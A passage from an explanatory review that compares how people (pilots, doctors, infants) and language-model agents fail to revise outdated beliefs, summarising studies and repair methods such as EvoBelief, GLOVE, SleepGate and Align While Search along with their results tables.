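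Some pilots continue even though they know about the danger. *Pressing the Approach* (Berman and Dismukes, 2006) discusses the Flight 1420 accident, in which the crew knew from the outset that thunderstorms could affect their approach to Little Rock. We can't tell from accidents alone how often crews make the same choice and land safely. The Conversation's *How does the cockpit pecking order impact decision making* cites a 2011 study in which pilots continued 95% of the unstable approaches they should have abandoned. Most of these landings presumably ended well, so experience may teach pilots that continuing is safe.

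Continuing a flight as planned is sometimes the right decision. In a simulated flight with 20 pilots, Wiggins found that those who made better use of weather cues were more likely to continue as planned. If we count every continued flight as a failure to revise, we misjudge these pilots, and we make the same mistake if we fault the treasure agent for sensibly returning to an empty place.

### Doctors who start with the wrong diagnosis

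Clinicians can also make what is often called a fixation error, where they settle on an early explanation and neglect the evidence against it. Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, tested this with a mannequin that simulated a patient having a heart attack. When asked why he had come, the patient said, depending on the group, that his family doctor had called the case an emergency, a heart attack, or a blood clot in the lung. The patient was otherwise the same for every group.

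| Participants | Correct diagnosis after hearing only "emergency" | Correct diagnosis after hearing "blood clot in the lung" |
|---|---|---|
| 156 medical students (including a group told "heart attack") | 92% | 27% |
| 44 physicians | 95% | 65% |

The participants who heard the wrong diagnosis even had an extra minute. Few of the students used it to check the suggestion, and the students asked a median of one question about the symptoms or risks of a clot. Those who asked what the chest pain felt like and where it spread were more likely to reach the right answer. Students who had shown on a written test that they knew these were typical signs of a heart attack were no more likely to ask about them.

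A referring doctor's opinion is evidence, so giving it some weight was reasonable. The patient's condition also stayed the same, so the experiment tests whether doctors correct a wrong belief rather than whether they notice a change. The effect does not appear in every study. *The impact of the framing effect on performance* found that a misleading handover made no clear difference to how fast doctors reached the right diagnosis in a simulated anaesthetic emergency. However, *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, a pilot study, linked fixing on an early hypothesis to taking longer to reach the correct diagnosis.

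### Do people and models fail for the same reasons?

If two failures have the same cause, the same manipulation should affect both. Forgetting, for example, should get worse with time. A few seconds' wait makes the A-not-B error more likely in infants, but the text in a model's context doesn't fade over time. If a model loses track of old information that is still in its context, the problem must be in how it uses the text.

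Forgetting explains only part of the human failures. Infants reach for location A even with the toy in plain view at B, and people neglect a rate of change shown on the screen. When Haznitrama and colleagues let people see their full record in the card-sorting test, scores rose only slightly. A model with a complete record therefore avoids one human cause of error, but others could still affect it.

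Weak inhibition is a better candidate for a shared cause. Guo and colleagues' small models could give an old value while their internal activity still encoded the current one. Similarly, Diamond's infants have some memory of the object being at B but cannot stop themselves from reaching for A.

The resemblance is limited because those models had only read the old values, while the infants had reached for A themselves. If practice at reaching causes the infants' error, nothing in reading a list corresponds to that practice. A closer test would let one agent find an object at A several times, give another agent only a written report of the same finds, and then move the object to B in view of both. If only the agent that had acted kept returning to A, its own past actions would be the cause. The simulated homes come close to this test, but the models there explored rooms rather than repeatedly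 retrieving an object from one place.

A wrong expectation about how often the environment changes is the cause that people and models most plausibly share. It requires neither a body nor a failing memory, so it could mislead both in the same way. The small models in the chest puzzles learned from examples to switch almost ideally, much as people in Behrens and colleagues' experiment learned from outcomes. Both did better than Massey and Wu's participants, who had to work from stated numbers. Whether the rate of change is learned or stated may matter more here than whether a person or a model is doing the task.

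OLMo-3-7B may have neglected a stated failure rate in the same way, but nobody told it how often the locks changed. Massey and Wu's task would be a clearer test because it gives both numbers and has a correct answer for every ball. The task could be given to a language model almost unchanged, and fitting the same formula would show whether the model also treats a tenfold difference in the rate of change as only a threefold one.

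Comparing learning rates between people and models requires similarly matched tasks. The planet task gave both comparable choices, but it varied the order of the hidden states rather than how often they changed. It therefore cannot show whether the models would learn faster in a more volatile game.

The pilots' and doctors' failures have more varied causes. Some, such as stress and fatigue, depend on having a body, which a model lacks. "Limited attention" also means different things for pilots and models. A busy pilot looks at one instrument and misses another, while a transformer can draw on all of its context at once but may give the decisive line too little weight. An agent resembles the pilot when it needs a separate step to check something and doesn't take it.

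Models could still learn the behaviour that stress causes in people without feeling stress themselves. The chest-puzzle models copied players who switched late, and larger models could similarly learn persistence from written records of people who changed course too late. But Centaur's results suggest that training on human choices does not always reproduce human behaviour.

Zhang and Li's gene experiment is a closer parallel to the study of doctors. Both studies kept the evidence the same and varied the strength of the earlier belief. Students diagnosed the heart attack far more often without the misleading suggestion, and agents followed the reversed data far more often when meaningless labels hid the genes' names. A strong prior belief can therefore override evidence that people and models would otherwise follow. The mechanisms may still differ, because the students often failed to ask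 for the evidence, while the agents already had it in their data files.

The sunk-cost effect is harder to apply to models. A pilot who turns back loses time, money and perhaps pride, whereas a model loses nothing it owns. But training that rewards finished tasks could make a model less likely to abandon one. A version of the pilots' experiment could test this by having a guard block an agent's route either early or late in a task, with the same distance remaining in both cases. A late block also comes after more text, so another agent should read an equally long record of someone else's work before meeting the guard. If the agent that had done the work itself persisted longer, the length of the record could not explain the difference.

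## What the repairs reveal about the causes

Each explanation predicts that a different repair will help. For example, if outdated lines crowd out the current one, removing them should be enough, and checking the environment again should add little. The table compares these predictions with the results.

| Explanation | Repair that should help | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier values interfere with the latest one | Remove old entries or reduce attention to them | Shifting attention to the current value fixed most errors in one small model. Agents that kept only their latest record still failed if they never retried a move. |
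| Models see the new evidence and keep the old belief | Make the model compare the result with its expectation and write down what it now believes | Large gains for small trained models, slight ones for a capable model |
| Models do not look for the change or find its cause | Test the environment again, or tell the agent what changed | Retesting raised success from 0% to about 75% in one game, and telling agents closed most of the adaptation gap. Forcing agents to run more tests did not help. |
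| Training teaches models to expect a stable world | Train on environments that change | Large gains, mostly on the kinds of change in the training data |
| Transformers keep no stored state that they overwrite | Keep the state outside the model and overwrite it there | A program that stored and dropped rules for the model recovered from a silent change. An accurate table of locks helped another model less than fresh reasoning did. |

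A repair can work without removing the original cause. For example, a program that records the guard's position would help an agent that loses track of the guard, whatever the reason. A repair can also fail even though it targets the right cause. If an agent chooses poor tests, making it run more of them won't help much.

### Rules that evidence can overturn

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, store an agent's beliefs about its environment outside the language model, as a list of rules. Each rule says that if a condition holds and the agent takes a certain action, a certain result follows. For example, if the agent is holding the blue key and uses it on the door, the door opens. The system handles rules in four steps:

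1. It proposes a rule when a result contradicts its prediction, or when it needs to know something before it can decide.
2. It tests the rule through ordinary actions or through experiments, and fixes in advance which results would count for and against it.
3. It lets the rule guide actions only after independent support, normally from at least two episodes with different objects.
4. It narrows, suspends or retires the rule when contrary evidence arrives.

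The researchers tested EvoBelief in a grid game that changes without notice. The agent has 24 steps to get through a locked door and lift a box in the next room. Of the three keys, only the blue one works in episodes 1 to 20, and only the green one works in episodes 21 to 40. The red key matches the door's color but never works.

In the simple version, the right key opens the door and the agent can then lift the box. In the second version, the agent can lift the box only when its hands are empty and the door is shut. In the third, the key only unlocks the door, and the agent must operate the door again with empty hands to open it.

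All the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5. One baseline had no learned rules, and the other, WorldEvolver, stores past experiences and updates its picture of the environment as it goes. The table shows success before and after the switch. Each figure is based on 60 episodes.

| Version | No learned rules | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 48% → 50% | 20% → 27% | 83% → 78% |
| Box lifts only with the door shut | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 95% |
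| Door opens in two steps | 2% → 0% | 7% → 17% | 78% → 82% |

In one run, an experiment in episode 5 supported a rule that the blue key opens the door, but the same episode refuted it because the rule ignored whether the door was locked. A more careful rule replaced it in episode 6 and guided every plan up to episode 20. After the switch, that rule failed in episodes 21 and 22. The system then set aside the old evidence and began experimenting again. The agent succeeded again in episode 24, and an experiment in episode 26 confirmed the new rule about the green key.

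The baselines' very low scores come from the extra conditions, which the model does not expect. In the simple version, neither baseline got worse at the switch. The agent without learned rules starts each episode fresh, so it never learns that the blue key works and has nothing to unlearn. The comparison therefore shows mainly that EvoBelief can discover hidden rules. Its recovery shows that it can also correct a belief it formed itself. Testing a version that learned rules but never retired them would show how much retiring them contributes.

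Success rose after the switch in two versions partly because the first 20 episodes include the time spent discovering rules that still held later.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Across the two harder versions, the full system succeeded in 79% of episodes. Without experiments it succeeded in 0.4%, because the important rules never gained enough support. In a separate set of games, a system that ran experiments but never acted on its rules succeeded in 57% of episodes, compared with 70% for the full system. Much of the benefit evidently came from the experiments themselves, which often opened the door in the process.

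This supports the view that agents fail because they do not look for changes. But removing the experiments also stopped the system from learning its first rules, so the result does not isolate what is needed to replace an outdated rule.

The experiments took about four steps per episode. The system still called the language model less often than the agent without rules (98 times per episode against 178), because that agent used all 24 steps in every episode.

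In EvoBelief, ordinary program code decides when to experiment, whether a result refutes a rule and when to drop the rule. The language model that proposes actions receives neither the rules nor any notice that a rule has overridden its choice. The system can therefore correct the agent's behaviour while leaving the model as prone to stale beliefs as before.

### Checking memories against the environment

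*GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) adds a checking step to agents that store past experiences. Each memory records a situation, an action and its result. When a new result conflicts with the stored ones, GLOVE repeats the action, then replaces the old records with the new results.

If an action always has the same result, one repeat is enough. For an action with K possible results, they prove that the estimated probabilities will differ from the true ones by at most ε in total, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

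number of repeats ≥ 2(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

If there are two possible results, and ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee requires 220 repeats. Fewer may be enough in practice, but checking takes much less work when results are predictable.

Yin and Du tested four changes with GPT-4o, using a simulated shopping site and a frozen lake:

- **Visible change in the shop:** an advertisement page appears after the agent clicks "Buy Now", and a different button now completes the purchase.
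- **Visible change on the lake:** the holes move.
- **Hidden change in the shop:** "warm color" used to mean yellow and now means red, which shows only in the agent's score.
- **Hidden change on the lake:** the two goals swap values.

The table gives success rates for the visible changes, which happened twice, and scores out of 100 for the hidden ones. Each figure covers 20 rounds.

| Change | No memory | Memory | Memory with GLOVE |
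|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, visible | 15% → 5% → 0% | 85% → 0% → 0% | 85% → 85% → 95% |
| Lake, visible | 0% → 5% → 0% | 85% → 0% → 0% | 80% → 75% → 80% |
| Shop, hidden | 82.5 → 87.5 | 100 → 75 | 97.5 → 93.8 |
| Lake, hidden | 0 → 0 | 47.5 → 50 | 35 → 97.5 |

The hidden change in the shop gives the clearest evidence that old memories do harm, because the agent with memories scored lower afterwards than the agent without any. After the visible changes, both agents failed almost every time. The agent without memory had also done badly before those changes, so its later failures don't help much in judging whether old memories were to blame.

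In the lake task, the hidden change barely affected the ordinary agent's score, so GLOVE's gain there was more than a recovery of lost points. Some other models did better after the goals swapped values. Llama 3.3 70B with an ordinary memory, for example, rose from 42.5 to 95, perhaps because the goal it already favoured had become the better one.

GLOVE does not help every kind of agent. One that wrote general lessons from its memories scored 75 after the hidden change in the shop, with or without GLOVE.

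### A move that nobody retries

An agent might avoid all this checking by keeping only its newest memories. Yin and Du compared GLOVE with six simpler rules for keeping only the newest memories, using Qwen3-30B on the lake. Before the holes moved, every agent completed all 20 rounds.

| Rule for updating memory | After the first change | After the second change |
|---|---|---|
| GLOVE | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
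| Keep only the latest result of each action | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Keep the latest three results | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Estimate from the latest five results | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Give recent results more weight | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Clear an action's record when a detector signals a change | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Clear the whole memory every 30 steps | 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

After the first change, moving down led into a hole, and the agents recorded this. After the second, moving down was safe again, but the agent that kept only its latest results never tried it in 381 moves. Its record was accurate when written, but the agent never received the evidence that would have corrected it.

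The agent made 381 of the 400 moves possible in twenty rounds of at most 20 steps, so it must usually have run out of time. It therefore had little to lose by trying, even if it occasionally fell into a hole.

This result separates the explanations better than GLOVE's own gains do. The agent had only one record for each action, so no older record of that action could interfere, and it did not ignore any contrary evidence about the action. It failed because it did not check again, which a belief that the lake rarely changes could explain. The result therefore also fits the idea that models expect a stable world.

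Yin and Du write that GLOVE can correct its record of an action even when the agent avoids that action. But their published procedure starts a check only after the agent has taken an action and got a surprising result, so it is unclear how GLOVE would correct the record of an action the agent avoids.

Checking adds steps, but the extra steps do not explain GLOVE's advantage. When every method had the same 310 steps after the changes, GLOVE spent 30 of them on checks and completed 31 rounds, while the best alternative completed 18. In the shop, however, adding GLOVE to one agent roughly tripled its interactions after the second change, from 136 to 419.

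Repeating an action also requires returning to the same situation, which an agent cannot do after sending a payment. A slower variant hides the contradicted memory and waits for new evidence. On the lake, it recovered in episodes 32 and 54, while the version that repeats actions recovered in episodes 26 and 45.

### Reducing attention to outdated entries

SleepGate, the method proposed in *Learning to Forget*, targets interference. It is inspired by sleep, which may help the brain weaken memories it no longer needs. Periodically, a small network gives each entry in a transformer's memory a score r between 0 and 1. In the version tested, the method multiplies each entry's attention weight by r⁵ and rescales the weights. Before rescaling, an entry that scores 0.01 keeps a ten-billionth of its weight. This leaves the old entries in memory, though the design also allows deleting them.

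The test resembles Wang and Sun's stream of updates, but with one key. It uses a transformer with 793,000 parameters, about one ten-thousandth the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Values in the stream | Correct, ordinary model | Correct, SleepGate | Old value given, SleepGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 82.5% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 99.0% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 97.0% | 3.5% |
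| 15 | 3.0% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 30.5% | 55.5% |
| 30 | 2.5% | 16.5% | 62.0% |

The first row undermines the comparison. Its stream holds only one value, so SleepGate's large lead there cannot come from suppressing old entries. The ordinary model was right only 8% of the time even with nothing to interfere, so it had hardly learned to look up a value. Both models trained for the same number of passes, but SleepGate had extra training goals, including labels that marked outdated entries. It also added 16% more parameters and a second pass through the model.

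*Learning to Forget* attributes SleepGate's decline at the bottom of the table partly to small amounts of attention leaking to each of the 29 old entries. But if each entry scored 0.01, all 29 together would keep only about three billionths of one entry's normal weight. If each scored 0.5, they would keep about 0.9 of it, enough to compete with the current value. The network must therefore have scored many outdated entries far too high. Suppressing outdated entries is easy once they are identified, but SleepGate could no longer identify them.

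### Probabilities for hidden places

An agent might revise its beliefs more reliably if it had an explicit probability for each place an object could be. *Align While Search* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives language models these probabilities when they search for objects in simulated homes. The model also writes general guesses about the household, such as "mugs often appear near the sink". After each observation, the model revises its guesses and the system adjusts the probabilities.

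To choose the next place, the model imagines what it might find in each and estimates how much that would reduce its uncertainty. The researchers measure uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all places. The expected reduction in H is the information gain.

Suppose a mug is in the drawer with probability 50%, the cabinet with 30% or the sink with 20%, so the entropy H is 1.03 nats. If a search always finds the mug when it is there, checking the drawer reduces H by 0.69 on average, compared with 0.61 for the cabinet and 0.50 for the sink. Under these conditions, checking the most likely place is always at least as informative as checking any other. Choosing by information gain leads to a different choice only when a search may reveal more than whether the mug is there, such as how the household arranges its kitchen.

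Bae and colleagues compared versions of the method in ALFWorld, the text-only household.

| Version | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Search at random | 74.6% | 19.8 |
| Start with probabilities but never update them | 82.8% | 14.5 |
| Update them and choose the likeliest place | 82.4% | 11.7 |
| Update them and search ahead without information gain | 85.0% | 14.7 |
| Update them and choose by information gain | 87.4% | 13.8 |

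Updating the probabilities did not raise success by itself, though it saved almost three steps. Success rose only when the agent also used its beliefs to plan where to look. This again suggests that recording a belief is of limited use unless it leads to better exploration.

Explicit probabilities also seem to matter less for stronger models. With Llama 70B, the method succeeded in 76.0% of tasks, compared with 60.5% for ReflAct, which makes the model reflect on its situation and goal in words. With GPT-4, ReflAct did slightly better, with 93.3% compared to 90.0%. The method makes extra model calls at each step to predict observations, but it used two to five times fewer tokens than strong competing methods.

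The objects stay in place during a search, so none of this tests belief revision after a change. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not handle moving objects. The one-step rule for the treasure moves some probability back to every other place as time passes. If the agent knew the hazard rate, this rule could extend the method to a changing home.

### Not retrieved or not believed

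An agent that acts on an old location may have failed to retrieve the new one, or may have read it but not believed it. The best evidence for a retrieval failure is that Guo and colleagues corrected most of Llama 3.1 8B's old-value errors by changing only the model's attention. The best evidence for disbelief is that the household agents kept ignoring an observation even after researchers had removed nearly all the older text.

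These results come from different models and tasks, so both can be right. Most repairs don't show which of the two failures was responsible. For instance, estimate-verify-update makes Wang, Leong and colleagues' agents compare each result with what they expected, but it also replaces most of the old record, so fixing either failure could explain its gains.

One of Yin and Du's tests suggests disbelief but does not establish it either. At every step in the shop, they showed an agent the current page, all its actions so far in that round, and one complete successful run from before the change. Its success fell from 95% to 0%. The agent may have distrusted what it saw, or the old run may have crowded out the newer text. The agent may also not have known which button was now right, as the agent without memory usually did not.

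A cleaner test would compare two agents. One would have the old record deleted but would not have to compare anything, and the other would keep the record but state whether each result matched its expectation. If only deletion helped, interference would be the more likely cause.

### Not noticed or not replaced

EvoBelief and GLOVE both detect a conflict and replace the old belief, so their overall gains do not show which step the model had failed at. Simpler memory rules separate the two steps better. One rule ran a statistical detector on each action's results and cleared the record when the results changed. The model still completed no rounds after the second change, because the detector could not detect a change in an action the model was not taking. Another rule cleared the whole memory at intervals, which needs no detection, and the model succeeded seven times. But this also discarded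 good memories, which probably explains the poor result after the first change.

Noticing the change matters in ordinary tasks too, since telling terminal agents what had changed closed most of their adaptation gap. More reasoning also helped some of them, but it may have helped them notice the change, adapt to it, or both.

Other failures occur after the agent has the evidence. In the factory task, GPT-6 Sol ran the right pair of tests and still reported the old direction. Only prompting the agent to look again would not fix this. EvoBelief might, because its code compares the result with the rule instead of relying on the model to draw the conclusion.

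EvoBelief also deliberately delays replacing its beliefs. It kept its blue-key rule after the first failure and dropped it after the second. This delay protects good rules in a noisy environment, but the grid game has no noise. Success in the game was almost the same whether rules needed independent confirmation before guiding actions (70%) or not (68%).

### Learned or built in

If the fault is built into transformers, changing only their training should not remove it. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose beliefs drift away from the true state of a problem, after which the agents repeat themselves or take useless actions. Its training method stops the unproductive end of an attempt from distorting what the model learns. The method raised performance by up to 30 points across five tasks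 and cut token use by up to 34%. Training on altered environments has also produced large gains without a new kind of model.

*Agent-BRACE* (2026) separates an agent's beliefs from its choice of actions and trains it to state those beliefs explicitly. This raised success by 14.5 points over strong reinforcement learning baselines for one small Qwen model and by 5.3 points for another. The gains are consistent with a limit learned in training, but also with one built into the architecture, because the agent now has a compact written state that an ordinary transformer lacks.

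Training can also create rigidity. Bae and colleagues trained an agent on expert searches, then moved the objects to new places in similar homes. In 84.5% of searches, the agent visited rooms in much the same order as in training. Copying the expert searches is not the whole cause, though, because GPT-4o-mini also repeated itself without this training. Only 21% of its action sequences were distinct, compared with 50% when it used explicit beliefs.

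The opposite test keeps the training the same and changes the design. The two OLMo 3 models come close to this, and the one with recurrent layers tracked swaps no better than the transformer. Evidently, a state that the model can overwrite is not enough if ordinary training does not teach the model to use it. Training is not always enough either, since small transformers trained directly on sequences with swaps did not fully learn them, even at the lengths used in training. This points to a built-in limit, but one that applies to long chains of dependent changes and not to a single change, such as a guard who has moved once.
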